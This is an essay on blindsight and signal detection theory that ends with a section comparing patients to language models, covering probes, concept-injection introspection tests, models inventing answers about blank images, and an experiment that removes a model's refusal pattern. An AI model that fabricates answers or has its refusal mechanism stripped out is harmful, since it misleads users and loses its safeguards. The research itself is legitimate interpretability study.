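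### Two places for a criterion

GY's bias almost vanished when experimenters allowed him to guess, so the criterion he uses to decide what to say can move. Either Ko and Lau are wrong that a criterion has stayed in the same place since he was eight, or they are describing a different criterion, which instructions do not affect.

Michel and Lau's perceptual criterion is the threshold for experience itself. If an injury weakens the signal and neither this criterion nor the response criterion adjusts, the patient experiences less and says "yes" less often. Encouraging him to guess moves only the response criterion.

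We cannot tell from the measured c which criterion is responsible, as Witt and colleagues pointed out in 2015. Michel and Lau therefore cite cases in which c changes although the observer's policy presumably does not. One is the sound-induced flash illusion, in which people see a single flash as two if two beeps come with it. Another is a display in which two discs cross but appear to bounce if a sound plays when they meet.

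Perception and decisions can be biased in opposite directions. Fritsche and colleagues (2017) found that a stimulus looked less like the previous one than it really was, while people's decisions about it shifted towards their previous decision. The effect on appearance depended on where the two stimuli were, whereas the effect on decisions was independent of location and grew while people held the stimulus in memory.

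Michel and Lau also cite evidence from brain activity. This includes the results with V1 in mice and with excitable human cortex, which shows up as weak alpha and beta rhythms just before a stimulus. It also includes a 2018 experiment in which Crapse, Lau and Basso made monkeys readier to report a target by altering activity in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals directly from the eye.

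This is good evidence that c does not always measure a person's policy, but weaker evidence for a threshold that activity must pass before anyone experiences anything. Suppose that excitable cortex adds half a standard deviation to every reading, whether or not there is a target. The target and no-target distributions both shift upwards relative to a fixed response criterion. The measured c then falls by 0.5 and d′ stays the same, even though the observer has only that one criterion. An illusion can also change what people see even if there is no threshold for seeing.

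Phillips mainly doubts the threshold. He says it resembles older theories in which a stimulus had to reach a fixed intensity before anyone could perceive it, and that signal detection theory largely displaced those theories. Michel and Lau agree that there is no fixed intensity below which people can detect nothing, but this claim is about performance over many trials and leaves open whether a person experiences a very faint stimulus on every trial. They accept that memory may work differently. For example, a new acquaintance may seem very slightly familiar even when we are sure we have never met.

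Phillips also argues that an account with a single conscious signal and a response criterion is simpler than one with two criteria. He concedes that this advantage disappears if there are independent reasons to believe in perceptual criteria. He would rather describe the visual system as a decision maker with its own response criterion, separate from the person's. This is close to what Michel and Lau need, since their account also requires a criterion that the person does not control. The two sides still disagree about whether activity below that criterion is experienced.

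### Which interval looked clearer?

Rewards are one way to separate the two criteria. If an experimenter pays GY for every correct "yes", a response criterion should fall at once. GY could also adjust a display in his sighted field until it looks like the stimulus in his blind field, as he did for Stoerig and Barth. If the money changes his answers but not the match, it has probably moved only the response criterion. If the match changes too, either the money has changed how he sees the stimulus or he is reporting the match differently, and it would take a further test to tell which.

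A second test would show GY two intervals, one of them empty, and ask which *looked* clearer. An observer with a d′ of 1.5 and a response criterion but no threshold for experience can compare two faint experiences that he would deny separately, so he should be right 86% of the time. If experience also has a threshold, at c = 2 (2 standard deviations above the neutral point between the curves), targets pass it 11% of the time and blanks almost never. On most trials he would then see nothing in either interval and have to guess, so he should be right only about 55% of the time. His score should rise to 86% if the experimenter then asks which interval *had* the target and tells him to follow any hunch.

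A large gap between these scores would be strong evidence for a perceptual criterion and hard for Phillips to explain. Equal scores would not settle the dispute, because the patient might answer both questions on a hunch.

### When activity counts as a sign of the world

Lau has developed the idea of a perceptual criterion into a theory of consciousness called perceptual reality monitoring. Activity in the visual system can come from light, random firing or imagination, so the brain must work out which activity reflects the world. On Lau's theory, a further process does this automatically, and a person consciously sees something only when that process classifies the sensory signal as a reliable sign of what is there.

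Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* presents Lau's explanation of blindsight, in which the sensory signal survives, allowing patients to guess correctly, but the higher-level representation that normally accompanies it is missing. Ko and Lau's model offers a possible reason for this. A process that learned how a healthy visual system responds to real objects might treat the weaker activity after an injury as noise, and telling the patient to guess would not retrain that process.

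One of GY's remarks fits this theory well. In a 1996 experiment by King and colleagues, he accurately and confidently distinguished a still grating from an oscillating one. When they asked why he was so confident, he said, "I imagined flicker, but I didn't actually see flicker." His brain may have attributed a real signal to his imagination. Phillips takes the remark as a sign of faint conscious vision, because healthy people sometimes say that a masked word seemed more like a mental image than a word on the screen. Both explanations allow that GY had some experience of flicker. If a patient experiences nothing at all, the theory would have to say instead that the process rejects the signal as noise.

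If Lau is right, lack of consciousness and distrust of the signal are not always competing explanations of why patients do not act unprompted. When the automatic process does not treat a signal as reliable, the person is not conscious of the stimulus and so has no apparent reason to reach for it. "He does not see the glass" and "his visual system does not treat the signal from the glass as reliable" would then describe the same failure at different levels.

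Other theories separate experience from the brain's assessment of whether its signals are reliable. Victor Lamme holds that visual awareness depends on signals that return to V1 from later visual areas, so a patient without V1 would lack awareness even if the rest of the brain assessed the remaining signals as reliable. The philosopher Ned Block thinks that people can experience more than they can think about or report, so someone could have an experience that never influences a judgment about what is real. Phillips thinks patients are conscious of whatever guides their voluntary choices, whether or not the brain has assessed it as reliable. If the assessment were retrained, experience should return on Lau's theory, while on Phillips's view patients could become more willing to acknowledge an experience they already had.

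Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel defend a version of perceptual reality monitoring in *Sensory Horizons and the Functions of Conscious Vision* (2025). They argue that conscious vision is too slow to guide movements as they happen and serves planning instead. Their evidence is that a later stimulus can change how an earlier one looks. For example, a rectangle that appears 200 milliseconds after two aligned lines can make the lines look misaligned. They infer from such effects that conscious perception usually takes at least 350 milliseconds. On this view, TN might not have needed conscious vision to sidestep in the corridor, but a thirsty person would need it to plan to pick up a glass.

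This would explain why clearly voluntary cases of unprompted action are so rare, but Phillips, in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, rejects the inference about speed. People may become conscious of a stimulus quickly but incompletely, and the experience may then change as more information arrives. He cites metacontrast masking experiments by Lachter and colleagues in which people detected the target much better when they answered quickly than slowly. They seem to have had the information briefly and then lost it. Fleming and Michel could say that the fast answers were unconscious, but Phillips replies that this is the point in dispute. His argument shows that late changes to an experience do not prove that it began late, but leaves open whether the fast answers were conscious.

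### Trust that a person can think about

The automatic assessment is different from the confidence people have after considering the evidence. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion can be certain they are equally long, but one still looks longer. The visual system continues to present the difference in length as real after the person has stopped believing in it.

In experiments, confidence also does not always match awareness. *Working Memory and Consciousness*, a 2018 review, describes work by Jachs and colleagues in which awareness of a stimulus strongly affected how well people discriminated it but affected their confidence much less. In an experiment by Charles and colleagues, people noticed their own errors more often than chance even when the stimuli were subliminal. People may therefore judge their answers using more than what they consciously see, so a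 good bet does not prove that the automatic process has accepted the signal.

GY could have learned from past results that his guesses are usually right, while the process Lau describes continued to reject the signals behind them. This would explain why he bet so readily on the blind side in 2011 while reporting almost no awareness there.

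## An imagined patient who trusts his guesses, and experiments that raise confidence

GY would bet on his guesses about his blind field, but only after an experimenter had asked him a question. If distrust is all that keeps patients from using the blind field at home, a patient who came to trust his guesses should start acting on them unprompted. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about what such a patient would be like. Psychologists have raised healthy people's confidence without making them more accurate, to see what else changes.

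### The superblindsighter

The best-known version of this patient is the "superblindsighter" in Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). An ordinary blindsight patient can guess only when someone offers him a few alternatives, such as X or O. Block supposes that training could teach a patient to prompt himself at will. The patient would then say he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field, although he doesn't see it. The knowledge would just come to him, as the answer to a problem sometimes does. Comparing his two fields, he would say that there is something it is like to see an X in the sighted field, but not to know about an X in the blind field.

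Block uses the case to separate two things that people call consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. The superblindsighter has access consciousness of the X without phenomenal consciousness of it. Block thinks the ordinary patient has neither, because the X can influence his guess but he can't reason from it until he hears himself answer.

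Marcel and others inferred from the inaction of Marcel's thirsty patient that consciousness makes information usable. Block objects that the patient lacks both phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. If the information never reaches the systems that control reasoning and action, that alone explains why the patient doesn't act, whatever he experiences. The lack of experience might still cause the lack of access, but Block calls this a bold hypothesis, and the patient's inaction does not establish it.

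He illustrates the danger with Martians who want to know what a drinking fountain in the Pentagon is for. They vaporise it, water spurts from the pipes, everyone comes out to look, and the Martians conclude that the fountain's function was to keep people in their offices.

In 1995 Block called it an assumption that ordinary blindsight patients lack experience, and said he was taking their word for it. In *The Anna Karenina Principle and Skepticism about Unconscious Perception* (2016), he adds that he never regarded blindsight as one of the most plausible cases of unconscious perception, partly because brain damage may affect how people arrive at their reports. So his superblindsighter example does not depend on any particular view of GY.

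### Trust alone would not make one

A superblindsighter must be able to tell whether a stimulus is present, as well as trust his guesses. Suppose a patient knows that he is right nine times out of ten when he has to choose between X and O. In everyday life he asks himself "X or O?" a thousand times, and on 50 of those occasions there is a letter in his blind field. He names 45 of the 50 correctly, but he also names a letter on the 950 occasions when there is none, because "neither" wasn't one of the choices.

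Like GY, he also needs to know *when* there is something to guess about.

Dennett had already proposed a way to train this second ability in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). The experimenter first tells the patient after each forced guess whether he was right, until his accuracy levels off and he realises he has a useful talent. (Without such feedback, Dennett says, the task is like going through a telephone book and guessing what make of car each person owns.) Then the cues stop, and the patient has to "guess when to guess", still with feedback. He might stay at chance because he can't discover when his brain has detected something. Or he might learn to respond without a cue, perhaps with the help of a device that at first signals changes in his body. Dennett declined to predict which would happen.

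If the training worked, the patient could make plans that depended on events in his blind field, just as he can with things he sees. When Dennett asked people whether the patient would be conscious of those events, they disagreed. Dennett's best evidence comes from a patient, DB. When a light moved slowly across DB's blind field, he could say whether it was moving vertically or horizontally only if someone told him to guess. When it moved faster, he reported the motion unprompted and copied it with his hand. He also insisted that he was conscious of it, since otherwise he couldn't have reported it.

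Dennett's imaginary critic, Otto, objects that learning to rely on one's guesses is not the same as seeing. Dennett agrees that a bare guess is a weak connection to a stimulus, but thinks training could strengthen it. He compares the patient to an apprentice piano tuner. At first the apprentice hears only that two strings sound bad together. With practice, he picks out the "beats", a pulsing that two slightly different pitches produce, and says that his experience has changed. Dennett thinks that if a patient became just as good at picking out events in his blind field, the patient might say he had become conscious of them, and we would believe him.

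The tuner's case shows that training can change what people say they experience. But he had normal hearing and was already conscious of the sound that contained the beats. The comparison makes Dennett's outcome plausible without ruling out Block's, in which the patient's knowledge improves but he still reports no experience.

### How much the patient would know

In his comment on Block's article, Dennett imagined a superblindsighter who knows far more and can tell us at once that his blind field contains a bright orange X, in Times Roman italic, about two inches high, on a blue-green background, with a smudge on it. Dennett finds it hard to believe that anyone could learn so much at a glance without any visual experience. He thinks Block has mistaken a difference in the amount and influence of information for a difference between two kinds of consciousness.

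Block replies that experience can carry very little information. With your eyes closed, you can distinguish only a few degrees of light and dark, but you certainly experience them. He then imagines a patient with fairly sharp blindsight whose *sighted* field deteriorates until he can distinguish only a few shades there. This patient gets more information from his blind field, where he experiences nothing, than from his sighted field.

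This is a good reply to anyone who says that experience is just plentiful information, but it is a weaker defense of the superblindsight example. Block accepts that in humans, a state carrying as much information as Dennett describes might always come with experience. Superblindsight as Block defines it needs much less information, so he can concede that a patient who detects the orange X might have to experience it, and still hold that one who detects only a horizontal line need not. *Superblindsight, Inverse Anton, and tweaking A-consciousness further* (2004) argues that Block should not concede even the first point, but it also denies that superblindsight is a case of access without experience.

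Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, also denies this. By Block's account, Kobes objects that the patient's visual state affects his reasoning only by causing the thought that there is an X. That thought is available to him, and he may well experience having it, but the visual state behind it is neither available nor experienced. So no single state has one kind of consciousness without the other. Block answers that a visual state that could only cause one particular thought would not count as accessible, and that the superblindsighter's visual information is supposed to be freely available for thinking. But Block also describes the information as popping into the patient's thoughts, which sounds more like Kobes's version. Their disagreement doesn't affect whether the patient would act unprompted, since the thought "there is a glass on my left" is enough to make a thirsty person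 reach.

It would also be hard to establish that a superblindsighter had no experience. He may deny seeing the line only because the experience is so odd, as Phillips suggests of GY. Dennett similarly objects that a person's word is the best test of what he has access to, yet Block uses it as his only evidence about experience.

### What should happen if a patient gained trust

Suppose an experimenter convinced a patient that his guesses about his blind field were reliable and changed nothing else. If distrust was all that had kept him from acting unprompted, he should now begin to do so, though his descriptions of what he experiences need not change.

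Phillips would expect a more confident patient to act more often and to say "yes, I saw something" more often, because he lists under-confidence among the causes of a conservative criterion in Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*. Brogaard and Gatzia hold that the information is not directly available to the patient. On their account, believing that the information is reliable should improve his bets but have little effect on his behaviour at home, unless the belief also makes the information available.

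On Dennett's view, as the patient in the longer training gets better at responding without cues and learns more each time, he should increasingly say that he sees. Block's distinction doesn't commit him to any of these predictions. Block finds it striking that there seem to be no superblindsighters, and suggests that experience may help to make information accessible. A single convincing superblindsighter would count against that suggestion, and against any theory on which a person must experience perceptual information before using it to decide what to do.

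Extra trust would also produce more false alarms. The earlier observer, with a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 2, acts on 11% of targets and 0.3% of blanks. If more confidence lowers his criterion to 1, he acts on 40% of targets but also on 4% of blanks. With a target present one time in 20, the share of his acts directed at a real target falls from about two thirds to about one third. An experimenter would need blank trials to tell a lower criterion from better vision.

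### Patients who practised

Block wrote in 1995 that training had produced several cases that looked a bit like superblindsight, but that none of the leads he followed had produced a real example. He considered the monkey Helen, but she had some visual cortex left, so she may have had visual experience. In *Blocking out the distinction between sensation and perception* (1995), Humphrey disputed Block's account of Helen. Block replied that even if Helen had no visual experience, she could not recognise shapes, so more evidence would be needed to make her a good example.

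Later training programmes had more success, but they did not produce superblindsighters. In 2006, Arash Sahraie and colleagues reported on twelve patients who practised detecting striped patterns in the blind field every day for three months. The patients became more sensitive there and reported more awareness. In 2009, Krystel Huxlin and colleagues trained five adults, with feedback, to judge the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots. Their performance returned to normal at the trained locations. The training also helped them detect light and faint moving stripes, but only at those locations.

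These patients became more likely to say they saw things, rather than to say they knew about them without seeing. Dennett would roughly expect this. It also fits Phillips's view, although someone who thinks the patients began with unconscious vision can say that practice restored conscious vision. The programmes are a poor test of whether trusting their guesses would make patients act unprompted, because training made the signal stronger or easier to use, and that might explain any unprompted action afterwards. They also measured performance in set tasks, so they don't show whether anyone started to turn towards things on the blind side at home.

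Block describes another result, which suggests that encouraging patients to examine their hunches could backfire. People with alexia, who after brain damage can read only letter by letter, can sometimes guess at words they had no time to read. In a 1994 study by Coslett and Saffran, patients guessed better when a word appeared for a quarter of a second than for two seconds. Block suggests that the longer exposure gave them time to start spelling the word out, and that this deliberate strategy displaced the guess. He also notes that the best guessers among patients with such conditions tend to be those whom researchers judge passive. If blindsight works the same way, a patient who stops to ask himself whether he detected something may lose the hunch he was trying to assess. Trusting his guesses might then help mainly because he would check them less.

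### Raising confidence but not accuracy

Training changes too many things at once to show what confidence does by itself. Outside the laboratory, confidence and accuracy usually rise together, so people who act more when they are confident may simply be responding to a better signal. Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, shares Michel's worry about the apparent benefits of consciousness.

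In one method, an experimenter lays two sets of stripes over each other, one tilted left and the other right, and asks which is stronger. Observers have to compare the two sets to answer, but when they rate their confidence, they give too much weight to the evidence for the answer they chose and too little to the evidence against it. Raising the contrast of both sets therefore makes people more confident, even if the comparison is no easier.

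Suppose that each set of stripes produces a reading with a standard deviation of 1, and that the observer chooses the tilt with the higher reading. The table compares two rules for calling an answer "confident". Under the first, an answer is confident if the reading for the chosen tilt exceeds 1.5, whatever the other reading is. Under the second, it is confident if the two readings differ by more than 1.5.

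| | Weak stripes | Strong stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading for the correct tilt | 1 | 2 |
| Average reading for the wrong tilt | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | 76% | 76% |
| "Confident", judging by the chosen tilt alone | 35% | 79% |
| "Confident", judging by the difference | 40% | 40% |

Adding the same amount to both readings doesn't affect their difference, so accuracy stays at 76%. An observer who also based confidence on the difference would be no surer than before. Real people behave more like the observer in the fourth row. (Noise tends to grow with contrast, so in practice experimenters usually have to widen the gap between the two sets to keep accuracy equal.)

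### What people did with the extra confidence

Ai Koizumi, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau used this method in 2015 to test whether confidence improves cognitive control, the ability to direct one's own behaviour towards a goal. In one experiment, the tilt of the stripes signalled whether to respond or hold back. People were no better at holding back after the stronger stripes, which made them more confident. In a second experiment, the tilt signalled which task was coming next, and greater confidence did not make people better prepared for it.

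Jason Samaha and colleagues found much the same for working memory in 2016. People had to remember the tilt of stripes over a short delay. They were more confident when both sets of stripes were stronger, but their memory was no more accurate, whether they had to remember one item or three.

Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung got a different result in 2018 when they let people decide what to do next. Observers saw eight coloured shapes and judged whether the average colour was nearer to red or to blue. The judgment is hard if the average is close to the middle, or if the average is clear but the individual colours vary widely. The researchers matched accuracy across these two kinds of display, but people were less confident about the varied colours. When 20 people could ask for more information before answering, they asked more often with the varied colours, although without it they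 were equally accurate on both kinds of display. A preregistered experiment with 50 people replicated this.

Later experiments found that confidence also affects how people use a judgment after making it. Samaha, Switzky and Postle reported in 2019 that people's estimates of a tilt shifted towards the tilt they had seen on the previous trial, and shifted further when the researchers had raised confidence in the earlier estimate without making it more accurate. In 2020, Max Rollwage and colleagues raised confidence in judgments of moving dots in a similar way. When people then saw more of the motion, they changed their minds less readily.

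Confidence affected whether people looked for more evidence, how far they relied on an earlier judgment, and how easily they revised it. It did not improve their ability to stop a response, prepare for a task or remember a tilt. Reaching for a glass unprompted seems closer to the first set of results, because the patient is already able to reach and the question is whether he decides to. The distinction is tentative, though, because the experiments used different tasks and ways of changing confidence, and failing to find an effect in a small sample doesn't show that there is none.

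Changing the display also changes more than confidence. Stronger stripes are easier to see, and varied colours may give people a specific reason to look again. In 2016, Aurelio Cortese and colleagues avoided this problem by shifting confidence without changing the display. They scanned ten people and rewarded them whenever their brain activity resembled the pattern that accompanied high confidence or, in other sessions, low confidence. The participants did not know what earned the reward. Their confidence shifted in the intended direction, but their accuracy did not change. Researchers could use the same method to test whether confidence alone changes what people choose to do.

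### From visible stripes to a blind field

The simplest of these methods may be the most relevant for a patient. In 2024, Hélène Van Marcke and colleagues gave healthy people misleading feedback during practice about how well they were doing compared with others. This changed their confidence in a later test but not their performance. A second experiment had the same effect by making the practice easier or harder. Many patients have received something like the discouraging feedback for years, since doctors tell them they are blind on one side and every collision seems to confirm it. An experimenter could easily reverse this by truthfully telling a patient that he was right on 85% of his guesses, without giving him more practice.

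However, none of the experiments with healthy people tested unprompted action. The observers knew that there was a stimulus on every trial, could usually see it, and had to respond to it. Their confidence was about which answer was right, whereas a patient at home first has to suspect that something is there.

This difference matters because, in Desender and colleagues' experiment, people who were less sure looked for more information. A patient who merely doubts his impression that something is on his left should do the same, most obviously by turning his head. Patients seldom seem to do this, which is the opposite of what simple doubt would lead us to expect. A patient would have no reason to look if he had dismissed everything from the blind field as meaningless, or if he had no impression at all. Telling a patient his score could distinguish between these two cases. If he had been dismissing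 his impressions, he should start to glance to his left, and more often when something is there than when nothing is. If he had no impressions, he may bet more on his guesses, but he still wouldn't know when to look.

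## Language models that do not report what their internal states register

A patient who never looks to his left may be dismissing his impressions or may have none, and nobody can tell which directly from his brain. Researchers can get closer to an answer with a language model because they can record all of its internal states, change them and rerun the same trial. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare what those states contain with what the model reports.

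A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a probability, and these probabilities determine the answer.

### What a probe can find

Suppose an experimenter gives a model a completely black image. She could train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect from the model's activations that the image is blank. She could make the model choose between "blank" and "not blank", much as GY had to choose between two intervals. Or she could ask how many dogs are in the picture and see whether the model mentions that it is blank.

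A model's correct choice is comparable to a patient's correct guess, because the information must have influenced the answer. A successful probe is weaker evidence, since it may pick up information that plays no part in the model's output. Similarly, a patient's eyes still work after the loss of V1, so someone recording from his retinas could tell whether a glass was in front of him even if he could not guess correctly himself.

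Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, ran the experiment with black images on nine models that answer questions about pictures, using 1,000 questions per model. Probes distinguished black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model. In 47.8% of the 9,000 cases, the model refused to answer or pointed out that the image was blank. In 28.1%, it made up an answer, even though the black image had made statements such as "The image is completely black" much more probable and had changed the model's answer probabilities. (Earlier versions of the paper reported more made-up answers because they miscounted many refusals.) In most of the other cases, the models' outputs hardly depended on the image.

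The probes are the weakest part of the evidence. In eight of the nine models they worked from the first layer, which is close to recording at the retina. Hong and Quan acknowledge that their probes do not show that a model uses the signal. The changed probabilities are better evidence because they show that the blank image affected the output.

Pixtral-12B gave an answer about the missing picture in 72% of cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% to 98%. Probes succeeded in all the models, so a model's failure to mention the blank image is weak evidence about whether its internal states registered it.

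### A model that always answers "yes"

A model asked a direct question can also fail to report what its internal states register. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logic problems and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The conclusion followed in half of the problems, but the model answered "yes" every time, so it scored exactly 50%.

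A probe nevertheless ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time, including for kinds of argument that it had not seen in training. Villuri and colleagues then did nearly as well without a probe. They treated a stronger preference for "yes" over "no" as a sign of validity, which ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time (a d′ of about 1.7). But the preferences were centred 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to "no", so the model always answered "yes".

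Moving the switching point to a value fitted on other arguments raised accuracy to 81%. An observer with a d′ of 1.7 and a neutral criterion would score 80%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mostly because the examples shifted the model's preferences back towards the switching point.

This result fits the criterion account of blindsight, with "yes" and "no" reversed. A fixed bias hid good sensitivity, and no second signal was needed to explain it. The result shows that this can happen, but not that it happened in GY. Uninformative answers also do not always hide information. When the same researchers asked where an ant would end up after a long series of moves on a grid, the model's preferences and the probe were both close to chance, so there was little for the model to report.

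A yes-no task can be less informative than forced choice even after the criterion is removed. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis, such as "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book". The models either chose the better sentence for a given context or judged each one separately with "yes" or "no". Pasternak scored both tasks by comparing the two sentences in a pair, so a general preference for "yes" could not affect the result.

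After correcting for bias, the models still usually did better on forced choice than on single judgments, especially the larger models. Pasternak suggests that seeing the sentences side by side makes it clearer what to judge. GY showed a similar advantage on forced choice with stationary targets, which many researchers took as evidence of an unconscious signal. The model results suggest that there may be a more ordinary explanation, since a comparison can be easier than a single judgment.

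### Injected concepts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether several of the company's Claude models could detect a concept he had added to their internal states. For example, he recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one, while adding the "bread" pattern to its activations.

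Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the standard models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain its reports.

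Sometimes the injected concept affected the model's answer even when the model failed to report it. With "ocean" injected, the model once said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said "yes" on 42% of trials with an injection and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers after an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept. The model said "yes" more often when asked this open question, but those answers were less informative.

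Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed an earlier part of the conversation. They stopped the injection before asking about it, so only traces in the model's stored states could reveal it. When they asked without any added explanation, the average probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. These averages rose to 39.9% and 0.8% when they added a document that explained how a model might have access to its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

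The table gives d′ and c for both experiments, calculated with 0.5% in place of the false-alarm rate of zero in the first row.

| | "Yes" after injection | "Yes" without injection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, told about injections | 20% | 0% | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, asked about "anything unusual" | 42% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
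| Qwen, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

For Qwen, both the criterion and the sensitivity changed. If the document had only lowered the criterion, hits would have risen to about 1.1% as false alarms rose to 0.8%, far below the observed 39.9%. The d′ of 0.13 is imprecise because it comes from such small percentages, but no plausible rounding error would change this conclusion.

Although d′ was low without the document, the model still contained information about the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The same rise and fall appeared with different prompts. The researchers could also partly recover which of nine concepts they had injected, even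 without the document.

The table therefore shows the sensitivity of the model's *answers*, and the document seems to have improved how well the internal signal reaches them. It may have strengthened the signal too, since the concepts became easier to recover. But recovering a concept shows only that the injection still has effects, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept, and not that the model recognises it as an injection.

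The document also works a little like telling a patient that blindsight is real and that his guesses are good. Results from another model show how this could mislead. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same document raised the false alarm rate to 97%. The overall accuracy of 38% implies that this model said "yes" on only about 73% of trials with an injection. Anyone who tested it only with injections would have seen an impressive detection rate and missed that the model said "yes" more often without an injection.

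All these experiments involve asking the model a question. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, come closer to measuring what a model reports without being asked. They injected off-topic patterns while a model was answering ordinary requests. The Llama model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" in 3.8% of cases. It may partly have been reacting to the off-topic words it had just written. This rate is hard to compare with Lindsey's 20% because the models and tasks differ.

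### What training changes

Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. In this post-training, the model first learns to imitate example answers and often later learns to prefer the better of two answers. Post-training affects how readily a model reports an injection.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the Gemma 3 model's reports of injected patterns to two groups of internal features. One group promotes "no" as the default answer. The other responds to injected patterns and suppresses the first, which allows the model to say "yes". This is about as close as anyone has come to observing a response criterion directly, since the model needs evidence to overcome the default and would need more if the default were stronger.

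Macar and colleagues also removed a pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests. Reports after an injection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They call the increase in false alarms modest and conclude that the model had an ability it was not showing. But that increase matters more than its size suggests, because small changes in a rate near zero are large changes in z. After the removal, d′ was 1.8 and c was 0.55. If the true false-alarm rate before the removal was one in 1,000, d′ was already 1.85 and only the criterion moved. If it was one in 200, d′ rose from 1.3 to 1.8. An observed rate of zero can't distinguish these cases without a great many control trials.

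Another of their results is better evidence of improved sensitivity. Training a small adjustment to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in that training, without increasing false alarms, which lowering the criterion alone could not do.

Post-training can create both the ability to detect an injection and the tendency not to report it. Before post-training, Gemma 3 answered "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo, false alarms stayed high after the imitation stage, and only preference training enabled the model to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one.

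Post-training can also make answers worse. In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Jochen Laubrock compared how well six models judged, before and after post-training, whether German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the articles and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' own answers were mostly close to chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average, with decreases in 14 of 18 comparisons.

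After post-training, one Qwen model did worse than chance on the newspaper articles. Its d′ was −1.01 because it used the available cues in reverse, giving more weight to "AI" when a person had written the text. Laubrock points out that no criterion can explain this, because a criterion shifts the answers to all texts in the same direction.

A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes on the chats, with a d′ of 1.73, so much of what the probes found may already have been in the text.

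Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could detect whether these statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several models did not use this information in their answers until after post-training. Laubrock also trained one model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of the chats reversed, probably because the signs of AI writing differ between news and chat.

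The models' behavior in a pilot test in the same paper seems closer to GY's caution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages themselves, but GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude at most 14%. Judged by its answers alone, Claude would have seemed barely able to tell AI messages from human ones, but its confidence ratings ranked the AI messages higher 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt.

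### Stated confidence

If confidence ratings can pick up information that a "no" leaves out, they could also help to interpret cases where a model reports nothing. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses them to estimate a model's criterion and whether its two curves have the same width. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d′ to ratings on different scales, which is a sensible check given how much GR's and SL's reports changed when they had four answers to choose from.

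*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will later decline to answer than of whether its answer was right. A score based on the model's output probabilities showed no comparable difference. Low stated confidence may therefore partly reflect a tendency to withhold answers, which is closer to a high criterion than to weak evidence.

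Models also differ in how useful their confidence is. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures how much information a model's confidence carries about its accuracy. When models kept only the half of their answers they were most confident about, accuracy rose more for those whose confidence carried more information. GY seemed partly to lack this ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when he bet on his blind field, and a patient would need it to know which impressions to act on.

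### Whether missing use still counts as evidence

Dehaene and Naccache wrote in 2001 that unseen stimuli never spontaneously induce behaviour. They still connect consciousness with use in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), which argues that being conscious of something simply means that the information is available for report, reasoning and whatever problem is at hand. If so, a failure to use information counts against consciousness of it. They also write that a key difference between language models and the brain is that the models mostly react to input and have little activity of their own.

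Their article is a commentary on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues. That paper identifies patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that make the model more likely to produce a particular word later. When the researchers injected such a pattern and asked about it, the model usually named the corresponding concept, but not when they injected the rest of a concept's activity. So only some of the information in the model seems ready for report.

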